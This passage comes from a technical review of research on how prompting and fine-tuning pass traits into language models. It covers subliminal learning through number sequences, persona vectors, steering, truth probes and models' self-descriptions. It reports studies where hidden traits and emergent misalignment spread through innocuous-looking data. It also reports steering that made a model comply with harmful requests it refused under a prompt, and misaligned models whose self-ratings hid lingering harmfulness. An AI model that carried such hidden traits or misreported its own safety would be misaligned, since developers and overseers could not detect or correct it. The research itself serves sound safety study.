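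Starting from the same weights makes the first outcome more likely. The original study offered a theoretical argument, and a simplified version works for a teacher that acquired its trait through a small amount of training. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher's. On any input $x$, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about $J(x)\delta$, where $J(x)$ holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If a student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights change by

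$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\delta,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

$$\delta^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

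Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much a shared start matters. They trained thousands of students from small Pythia base models, some of which share their initial random weights or the order of their pre-training data. They looked for students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any of the control students, which had trained on numbers from a model with no added preference.

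| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |

Every row contains far more such students than expected by chance, so starting from the same model as the teacher helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Most effects between unrelated models were tiny, but the largest was 61 points. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, two different model families.

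### Disagreements over LoRA and Llama

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in open models is a by-product of LoRA. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at a middle rank. "Cat" appeared in 10.7 percent of answers at rank 2, 39.0 percent at rank 8 and 1.2 percent at rank 256. The rank that produced the strongest effect varied with the animal, and for eagles it was 128. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

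Other results contradict this as a general claim. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a Pythia model after full fine-tuning with the simplest standard training algorithm. Hu and colleagues trained only the embedding matrix, which converts tokens into the numbers that the network processes, without LoRA. This strengthened the effect in several assistant models, including two Llama models that had shown very little with LoRA. Full fine-tuning may still remove the effect in Qwen. The most consistent results in the original study came from OpenAI's models, and Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

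Researchers also disagree about which models show the effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding in Qwen2.5-7B. But in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), prompted teachers passed on a meaningful preference in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B, while in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), the same model named the teacher's preferred animal almost 100 percent of the time after training.

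The number of weight updates may explain part of this disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples as Nief and colleagues, in much smaller batches, so they made about 5,000 updates compared with about 450. But Hu and colleagues made ten passes over 10,000 examples and still saw little change in Llama with the standard method, so the number of updates is probably not the whole explanation.

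### A different system prompt

A small change to the system prompt can also remove the effect. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues trained students under this prompt and tested them with the same prompt, no system prompt, and a prompt that named ChatGPT and OpenAI instead. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal. For each animal, it uses the LoRA rank that worked best when the training and test prompts matched.

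| Animal | Before training | Same prompt in test | No prompt in test | ChatGPT prompt in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 39.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 71.9 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 21.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Even the 19.9 percent for wolves may come from the ChatGPT prompt rather than the training. Students trained under an empty prompt named wolves nearly as often when given the ChatGPT prompt.

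The prompt's exact wording changes the results in ways that are hard to predict. Replacing the default prompt with one that named Claude and Anthropic, in both training and testing, raised the best result for wolves from 50.4 to 75.8 percent but lowered the best result for cats from 39.0 to 2.6 percent. Hu and colleagues strengthened the effect by adding 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt in both training and testing. They suspect that the extra tokens give training more places to store something like an instruction.

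This fragility makes it harder to say how far the trait spreads. A preference can pass from number sequences to questions about animals, a very different subject, and then disappear when one sentence of the system prompt changes. Riché and Warncke saw a milder version of this fragility with emergent misalignment.

### Accidental links and related traits

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the teacher's numbers are related to cats in meaning. The teacher might choose certain numbers because of associations it learned from human writing, such as a cat's nine lives. Alternatively, the cat prompt might change which numbers it chooses through accidental connections in the network. A student with the same network would have the same connections, which would explain why it can link the numbers to cats when other models mostly can't.

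The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should drown out learned associations but create more accidental connections. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama-3.1-8B. This supports the explanation that accidental connections cause the transfer, although the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove they do so in ordinary models.

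If the links are accidental, there is no guarantee that a teacher that loves tigers and one that loves lions will write similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that related traits do tend to go together. They trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favorite colors, animals or cities, and measured how much each student's probability of every possible answer rose. For a teacher with trait $z$ and an answer $z'$, the score is

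$$SL(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right],$$

averaged over ten questions $q$. A teacher that preferred emerald, for instance, could raise "green" more than "emerald".

The teacher's own trait gained more than any other answer in about one in four of the 900 cases, compared with the one in 30 expected if the gains were random. In the other 678 cases, some other answer gained more, and in 508 of those, an answer from the same group as the trait did, such as a similar color. Transfer was stronger within groups than between them in all 30 combinations of model, trait category and type of data.

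These two studies can both be right. The prompts "you love tigers" and "you love lions" probably produce similar activations, which could shift the numbers in similar ways even if the numbers have no meaning. A developer who tests only for the teacher's trait can miss a larger change in a related one.

The pattern that carries a trait can be very simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences and built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Training on the artificial sequences kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models, so order or context must matter more in OLMo models.

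### The same numbers in a prompt

A model could in principle notice that some numbers are unusually common in a list in its prompt. The natural control is to put the teacher's sequences in the original model's prompt and ask that model for its favorite animal. Published results from this control are hard to find. Hadley and Gultepe report that in the original study, models given hundreds or thousands of the teacher's examples in the prompt couldn't identify the teacher's favorite animal. They don't say whether the models' own preferences changed.

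Hu and colleagues provide a less direct control. They asked GPT-5.4-mini to write system prompts that would make Qwen produce data like the examples it was shown, and gave it scores for earlier attempts. It never named the animal in 20 runs. Its best prompt for the cat data began by describing a strict solver of number puzzles. But a different model had written the numbers, and GPT-5.4-mini may not share that model's associations between those numbers and cats.

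Neither result rules out an effect from the numbers in a prompt. A model that can't tell which animal a list is associated with might still name that animal slightly more often when asked for its favorite. Nobody appears to have reported measuring this, so the effect on preferences is unknown.

A single number in the prompt can change a model's preference. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues looked for numbers that Qwen2.5-7B became more likely to produce when told to love an animal. They then told the model to love one of those numbers. When the number was 23, the probability that the model named the cat as its favorite animal rose from 1 to 90 percent. The method worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training in the original study worked for 7. In *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues raised an animal's probability from 1 to 93 percent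 in the same way, and still reached 75 percent when they wrote the number in Roman numerals.

For these prompts, the researchers picked the most effective number and told the model to love it, whereas the training data contains thousands of numbers from a teacher model and no such instruction. The links between numbers and animals are also much weaker on average than in the best cases. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested whether the numbers a model favors when told to love an animal are also the ones that make it favor that animal when it is told to love the number. Across 18 animals and 1,110 numbers, the average correlation was 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in the 70B version. It was slightly negative in two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into several tokens. Velmurugan adds that such results don't identify how a trait passes through training.

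Many weak cues in a prompt can also add up. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) put lists of ten animals before a question about whether the model preferred the number 5 or 7. The log-odds of each answer were roughly the sum of small contributions from the individual animals. The researchers could make Qwen2.5-14B pick either number more than 99 percent of the time by choosing animals whose contributions favored it. They call this an in-context analogue of subliminal learning. But they found these cues by testing thousands of random prompts, and across their experiments the gap between the most extreme prompts in each direction was about ten times the typical variation among random prompts. A teacher's numbers would probably favor one answer much less consistently than cues chosen by such a search.

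The most informative result keeps the weights fixed but doesn't rely on a model simply reading the data. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt $s$ that made the original Qwen most likely to write the teacher's answers, which means minimizing

$$L(s) = -\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, s)\right].$$

In theory, if the data is unfiltered, no prompt fits it better than the one the teacher had. The researchers first optimized a string of artificial token vectors by gradient descent, then used Qwen to put it into words and kept the wordings that fitted the data best. Of the 20 prompts they recovered, 18 named the right animal. With the recovered prompts, the model named that animal as its favorite 88 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent under its default prompt.

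So the same model can acquire the trait from a prompt, if some procedure first fits the prompt to the data. If number lists have no effect when a model only reads them, the important difference may be between reading data and optimizing something to fit it. Changing the weights is one way to do this, but fitting a prompt apparently works too.

### A surprise peculiar to training

If a direct test confirmed that reading the lists leaves preferences unchanged, that would mean training can change a model through statistical traces that the same model doesn't act on in a prompt. This would separate the effects of training and prompting more clearly than any other result so far. The old bird names also changed a model through training and not through a prompt, but a person can see that those names come from the nineteenth century, while nobody could predict a fondness for cats from a list of three-digit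 numbers.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* describes students that wrote their own answers to harmless questions while a misaligned teacher only rated how likely each token was. The students became misaligned, and more strongly than students that imitated the teacher's answers. The choice of data affected how much misalignment the students acquired, but the teacher determined where it appeared most strongly. This kind of training has no equivalent in a prompt, because pasting in the students' answers would show a model text that the teacher didn't write.

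Some of this signal may come from the probabilities the teacher gives to words related to the trait. Tang and colleagues used a similar method to pass on a preference for bears, and found that the teacher gave bear-related words a high probability far more often than the untrained model did. When they removed animal names from the comparison between teacher and student, the transfer fell sharply, though not to zero.

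Several findings weaken the claim that only training can produce such surprises. A one-line prompt reveals the link between 23 and cats, which is as strange as anything in subliminal learning. However, somebody had to search for that prompt, while a teacher with a trait can leave traces in its data without anyone intending it. The result of training is also partly predictable, since the search by Hu and colleagues can identify the trait before anyone trains a student. But it also identified the trait for datasets that barely changed the student, so it is better at showing what a dataset contains than at predicting its effect.

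The strongest evidence against the contrast between prompting and training would be a model whose preference shifted just from seeing the teacher's numbers in its prompt. To test this, a researcher could put the teacher's sequences in the original model's prompt, increase them from eight to several thousand, and compare the model's answers with those it gives after the same number of sequences from a neutral teacher. At roughly 100 tokens per sequence, a million-token context window would hold about 10,000 sequences, as many as Nief and colleagues used for training.

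## What prompting and training change inside the model

Prompting and fine-tuning can give a model the same trait, and researchers can compare activations to see whether the two also work similarly inside the model. They seem to be partly similar, because directions computed from prompts can predict and even control some effects of training. But similar behavior can come from very different internal changes. Fine-tuning a model to speak as a historical figure changed what it represented as true barely more than a prompt did, whereas training on bad medical advice changed it much more.

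### Computing a persona vector

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes this list as a position in a space with that many dimensions. Some directions in the space correspond to features of the text, and the position along each of these directions reflects how prominent that feature is.

A persona vector is a direction that tracks a trait. To find one for flattery, researchers write system prompts that ask for flattery and others that discourage it, and the model answers the same questions under both. A judge discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the prompt. The researchers then average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, and subtract:

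$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

In the usual method, a model answers 20 questions under each of 10 system prompts, arranged in five pairs, which gives 200 answers (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, *Steering at the Source*, 2026). *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied a version of this method to 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic".

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as language and subject, but leaves any other differences that come with the trait. If the flattering answers are also longer, the vector will partly be a direction for long answers.

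### Steering with the vector

To test whether the direction affects behavior, researchers add it to the activations while the model writes, with no prompt asking for the trait:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,v,$$

where $c$ sets the strength. If the answers become more flattering, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, then moving the activations in this direction can cause flattery. A negative $c$ should reduce it.

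When Izawa and colleagues steered two small models toward six personas, coherence collapsed quickly at high steering strengths, especially for extreme characters. Scores on a standard knowledge test barely changed for most personas, so that test would not have revealed the problem. The damage was smaller when they steered only three attention heads, which are components that bring in information from earlier tokens.

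Steering and prompting can also have different side effects. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B politely refused harmful requests when a system prompt gave it a cooperative persona, but complied when steering produced the persona. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can produce a trait, but a prompt for the same trait may also work in other ways.

### Comparing the vector with a fine-tuning shift

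The persona vector describes a change that prompts make in the original model. To measure the change that training makes, researchers run the same texts through the original and the fine-tuned model and subtract the average activations, which gives a shift $\Delta$. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions agree:

$$\cos(v,\Delta) = \frac{v\cdot\Delta}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

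It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a layer's activation has only three numbers. The average activation is $(20, 4, 3)$ in flattering answers and $(20, 0, 0)$ in plain ones, so the persona vector is $(0, 4, 3)$, with length 5. Fine-tuning on flattering replies moves the average from $(20, 0, 0)$ to $(20, 3, 4)$. This shift is $(0, 3, 4)$, also of length 5, and its cosine with the persona vector is $(4\times3 + 3\times4)/(5\times5) = 0.96$. Training has moved the model in nearly the same direction as the prompt did.

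Now suppose another fine-tuning run moves the average to $(20, 3, -4)$. This shift is just as long, but its cosine with the persona vector is $(12-12)/25 = 0$. A researcher who compared the activations themselves, without subtracting the starting point, would hardly notice the difference:

| Average activation after fine-tuning | Cosine between the two shifts | Cosine with the prompted model's raw activation |
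|---|---|---|
| (20, 3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| (20, 3, −4) | 0 | 0.94 |

The large first number is the same in every case and has nothing to do with flattery, but it dominates the raw comparison.

### A similarity above 0.90

This problem affects one of the most direct comparisons of prompting and training. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned ten versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each to have a high or low level of one of five standard personality traits, using 10,000 dialogues per version. They then compared the models' raw activations on a personality questionnaire. The activations of the original and fine-tuned models became less similar in deeper layers. But when the original model was prompted to adopt a personality, its cosine similarity with the fine-tuned model stayed above 0.90 throughout.

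The contrast between these two results suggests that the prompt and the training had something in common. The figure of 0.90 alone is much weaker evidence, because activations for unrelated texts can also be very similar. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity between emotionally neutral sentences of 0.69 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.85 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average of about 0.2 between different prompts in a Llama and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. Because this baseline varies, researchers have to measure it in the model and at the layers they are studying.

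A few extreme dimensions can cause much of this similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five dimensions accounted for most of the variation in cosine similarity, although they had little effect on the models' behavior. It recommends putting all dimensions on a common scale before comparing activations. Subtracting the overall average also helps. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), this reduced the average cosine between clusters of activations in a small Pythia model from 0.362 to 0.002.

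Even after these corrections, two shifts can be similar for reasons unrelated to the trait. A useful control would compare the shift from fine-tuning a model to be outgoing with the shift from prompting the original model to be shy. If their similarity is also above 0.90, the measure mostly reflects something else, such as the style of the dialogues. Sun and colleagues found evidence of a similar overlap in the weights. They subtracted the original weights from those of each of ten fine-tuned models, and the resulting changes had cosines above 0.3 with one another, even though some of the models were trained for opposite personalities. Subtracting one of these changes from the original model weakened the trait but also produced disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings".

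The researchers also compared the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on mathematics problems and found no significant difference. They conclude that the training adjusted personality without disturbing general reasoning. This result is consistent with a trait that is active only when relevant, but a measure of raw similarity could miss a small shift that would affect the tone of an answer.

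### Directions that exist before fine-tuning

Models form persona vectors long before anyone trains them as assistants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. Early base models can't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the story. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pre-training, though humor developed much later than evil. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. The pattern was broadly the same in Apertus-8B, which had different training data.

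The early vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is still far from chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A modest cosine can therefore reflect a real connection, although even a high cosine can be misleading.

If a model already has a direction for sycophancy, eight flattering replies might activate it whether they appear in a prompt or in training data. Some evidence supports this for training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work that found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. In that work, training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more evil. The researchers proposed measuring training data along persona vectors to identify suspicious datasets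 before using them.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests the connection by intervening in training. Qwen2.5-14B first processed the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Only the prompts changed, so any difference in the activations had to come from them. These differences shared a small set of directions across four unrelated subjects.

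Fine-tuning on harmful advice made 27.7 percent of the model's answers misaligned. Removing the prompt-derived directions from the activations throughout training reduced the rate to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the prompt-derived directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

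This is strong evidence that training can spread a trait through directions that a prompt also uses. But removing those directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions are responsible only for the spread. Removing them from a model that had already been fine-tuned reduced misalignment by only about a third. The results come from one model.

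### Different directions after different training

The training method can change the direction of the shift inside the model even when the data stay the same. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After LoRA, 3.4 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning. They also computed a misalignment direction by subtracting the average activation for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. LoRA shifted the model slightly in this direction (cosine +0.11), while full fine-tuning shifted it slightly away (cosine −0.10).

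As a control, the researchers repeated the measurement on 200 ordinary answers to other questions. The cosine was still lowest after full fine-tuning, at −0.21, but it was now slightly negative after LoRA too. The order of the methods was therefore more reliable than the claim that one moved the model toward misalignment and the other moved it away.

Drake and Eberstadt also built a persona vector from contrasting prompts. Adding it to the model produced misalignment, but it overlapped only modestly with the direction computed from misaligned answers. LoRA training on insecure code concentrated its weight changes along the answer-based direction at 3.7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. The weight changes were not concentrated along the prompt-based vector. Two reasonable ways of computing a misalignment direction can therefore lead to different conclusions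 about whether training resembles prompting.

Full fine-tuning doesn't generally keep traits confined. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22 percent of the answers to the general questions were misaligned.

A single direction also leaves out much of what training changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to compare four models before and after fine-tuning. Only 7 to 27 percent of the features changed. Most of the features with the largest changes concerned things like the structure of a conversation, with no obvious connection to alignment. Features for refusal, empathy and responding to a crisis became weaker. Any of these changes could cause unexpected carryover, including those that nobody has a persona vector for.

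### What a role-playing model represents as true

A persona vector can show that a model has taken on a character, but not how much else in the model has changed. A model that speaks as Charles Darwin will deny knowing about DNA. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether it also comes to represent Darwin's mistaken beliefs internally as true.

For each of its 15 personas, the study used 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

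To measure what the model represented as true, the researchers trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones using only the activations. They trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements about ordinary facts. If $s$ is the probe's score for a statement, and $m_F$ and $m_T$ are its average scores for false and true statements, the calibrated score is

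$$z = \frac{s - m_F}{m_T - m_F}.$$

A typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. The lift is the increase in this score after the model takes on the persona.

The researchers also tested whether the model would stand by the false beliefs. They presented a claim as the model's own earlier statement and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Character training, a method from Maiya and colleagues, trains a model to prefer in-character answers to its own and then to describe itself as the character. The last row shows a model with emergent misalignment rather than a historical persona.

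| Training | Lift in truth score | Defended the claim (%) | Reasoned from the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56 | 82 |

Fine-tuning on 300 answers taught the model to imitate Darwin convincingly, but it gave up his beliefs easily when challenged. It often took back a claim while still speaking in character. When the challenged statement was true and the person it was imitating would have believed it, the model defended it 64.9 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply giving in to every challenge.

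Prompting and fine-tuning appeared to have similar effects inside the model. The probe's scores fell for every kind of statement with a system prompt, with 32 biographical facts, and after fine-tuning, but they fell less for the persona's false beliefs than for the matched falsehoods. On the probe's uncalibrated scale, the difference was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.93 after fine-tuning, and 0.46 with the biographical facts, which established the persona only about half the time. The fine-tuned models also had the persona's system prompt during these tests, so fine-tuning added little to the prompt's effect.

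Character training made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern facts that the person would not have accepted. Prompting and ordinary persona fine-tuning, by contrast, did not significantly lower the probe's scores for such facts.

Training on bad medical advice affected beliefs far from medicine. The lift was largest for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators, and close to zero for false statements about ordinary facts. A longer training run doesn't seem to explain the difference from role-play. When the researchers trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the medical data, the lift was +0.17, compared with +0.44 for medical advice in the same experiment. The Lovelace model defended its false claims only 3.3 percent of the time.

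The depth of the change therefore did not depend only on whether the model was prompted or trained. Persona fine-tuning alters the weights, but by these measures its effects were close to those of prompting and far from those of other kinds of training. A developer can't assume that fine-tuning a model to adopt a character has changed its view of the world. However, both of the deeper changes did come from training, and the researchers had no prompted version of the misaligned model for comparison.

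### Limits of truth probes

The largest difference in the table is the hardest to interpret, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested the personas and the misaligned models on different statements. They used outdated beliefs about science and history to measure the lift from persona training, and denials and defenses of atrocities to measure the lift from training on medical advice. Some false statements may be easier to move than others, whatever the training. Testing every model on both sets would show how much of the difference comes from the statements.

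The lift within the misaligned model also depends on which statements are included. It averages +0.28 for the two categories that moved most, but about +0.11 across all 13 categories, which include ordinary facts.

The figures for character training and medical advice also come from different layers. The lift for character training was +0.124 at a middle layer but +0.20 at the deeper layer used for medical advice, so the gap is smaller when both are measured at the deeper layer. That layer is probably the better choice for both. In Llama, a probe trained on plain text distinguished true from false statements in chat format at the deeper layer, but did no better than chance at the middle one.

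Training can also change the direction that a probe is meant to detect, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. At the deeper layer, the average cosine similarity between the new and original probe directions was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, 0.58 after medical advice and 0.40 after character training. By this measure, character training changed the model's representation of truth the most. With the original probe, the lift from character training almost disappeared and the lift from medical advice grew, so the result for medical advice depends less on the choice of probe.

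It is also unclear whether the probes measure anything like belief. They might respond to how plausible a statement sounds or how likely it is to appear in text. The behavioral tests provide some evidence that the probes measure something like belief, since the fine-tuned personas defended about 27 percent of the claims with high probe scores and about 7 percent of those with low ones. But the two measures diverged in the misaligned models, which defended false claims of every kind, including ordinary factual errors whose probe scores had hardly changed. Some of their apparent conviction may therefore be a general tendency not to back down.

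A fairer comparison of prompting and training would use each method to give a model the same harmful persona, then test both versions on the same statements. The reckless advice that made Gemini answer harmfully when it was included in the prompt would suit this test, if researchers could find an open model that responds the same way. They could then check whether the prompted model also scores atrocity denials as more true, or whether only training changes how the model represents facts so far removed from the subject it was taught.

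## Models describing traits they were trained on or shown

A model fine-tuned to prefer risky gambles will often call itself risk-seeking, even though no training example described that preference and the prompt contains no gambles. Researchers call this behavioral self-awareness. A model with demonstrations in its prompt can also describe itself correctly, but it may only be describing what it reads there. Neither kind of self-description is a good guide to side effects. When researchers asked models that other people had fine-tuned whether they had become more or less safe, the models did worse than chance.

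### From acting to describing

In the best-known example, summarized in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions, then asked how they would describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking". Similarly, models trained on insecure code can state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

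When a model describes a trait it was trained on, the trait has spread, because the training data contained only choices or code. Training made certain choices more probable but never rewarded the model for describing itself, so a question about its habits is a new task. To test for the same effect with flattery, a developer could fine-tune a model on flattering replies to business plans, then ask it, with nothing else in the prompt, whether it gives people honest feedback.

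A model could describe itself correctly by guessing from what AI models are usually like. To rule this out, other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models reported these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) taught models the randomly generated preferences of 100 characters. Models above 0.6 billion parameters described preferences better than chance even before this training, probably by using common sense. They showed signs of reporting the random preferences faithfully only at 32 billion parameters. One such model reached a faithfulness score of 0.83 without being trained to report anything.

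### One direction is enough

A very small change to a model can produce a self-description. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used rank-1 LoRA on a single layer. At this rank, $B$ is a single column and $Ax$ is a single number, so the adapter always shifts the layer's output along the same line, and the input determines only the size and sign of the shift.

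The researchers trained models to take risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word before the model says it. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" For the gambles, they told the model that they had fine-tuned it to behave in a particular way and asked it to name the behavior. For the game, they asked which word it wanted the user to say. The table shows how often the answers correctly described the trained behavior.

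| Trained behavior | Rank-1 LoRA, one layer (%) | Larger LoRA, all layers (%) | One steering vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky gambles | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | 85 | 82 | 87 |
| Secret word "ring" | 66 | 72 | 66 |
| Secret word "spring" | 56 | 68 | 61 |

The rank-1 figures are for whichever layer worked best, and the paper gives no rates for the original models, so it is unclear how much of each figure comes from the training.

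For the last column, the researchers optimized a vector to make the training answers more likely and added it to the original model's activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes an earlier result of this kind, on risky gambles, as a sign that self-description depends partly on an introspective mechanism. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes the idea of risk more prominent, which could lead the model to choose risky gambles and also to use the word "risk" in answers about anything, including itself. To check, a researcher could ask the steered model how other assistants would choose. If it calls them all risk-seeking too, its self-description isn't specific to itself.

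Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the ability was domain-specific. They trained the same Qwen model separately on gambles and on insecure code, then compared the resulting directions, which had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Vectors from the gambles led the model to describe its code as insecure in only 18 to 22 percent of answers, and vectors from the code produced the risk-seeking description in 10 or 11 percent. Fine-tuning therefore seems to give the model a separate description for each habit rather than a general ability to introspect.

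### Self-ratings after harmful training

Self-descriptions can range much more widely after training that makes a model broadly harmful. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to undo the harm by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, counting only the worst of ten answers to each.

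The models rated themselves on six pairs of qualities, such as good or evil and trusted or feared. The researchers asked about each pair in four ways. One was a direct question, such as "Do you consider yourself harmless or harmful?" In another, they told the model that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, then checked which language it used. In the other two, they asked for a number or for agreement with a statement. Scores in the table run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Before fine-tuning, all three models scored 0.07 or 0.08 for harmfulness and at most 0.09 for their self-ratings.

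| Model and harmful data | Harmfulness after harmful training | Self-rating after harmful training | Harmfulness after realignment | Self-rating after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, wrong trivia | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, wrong trivia | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
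| GPT-4.1 mini, insecure code | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, insecure code | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, harmfulness and self-ratings correlated at 0.79, and in the full-size GPT-4.1 they rose and fell together. Self-ratings were less reliable in the smaller models. After realignment, the nano model trained on trivia was still nearly as harmful as before, but its self-rating had dropped from 0.65 to 0.14, so a developer who relied on that rating would have concluded that realignment had worked.

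The trivia models may have called themselves dishonest simply because they had learned to answer short questions wrongly. The original model calls itself honest, so "dishonest" would be the wrong answer. This would fit the fact that the trivia models rated themselves as very harmful when they had to choose between two words, but less so when they gave a number. It doesn't explain why self-ratings also rose after training on insecure code. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection.

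### Controls for reading and guessing

If a developer puts eight flattering exchanges in the prompt and asks the model whether it flatters people, "yes" may be correct, but anyone who read the exchanges could give the same answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection requires privileged access, meaning that nobody could work out the right answer from the input alone.

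They applied this standard to an experiment that had seemed to show introspection. The prompt contained example sentences with labels computed from the model's own activations, and the model had to label a new sentence. Llama-3.1-8B did well, but a simple classifier that used only the initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat it. When the researchers computed the labels so that they no longer depended on the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

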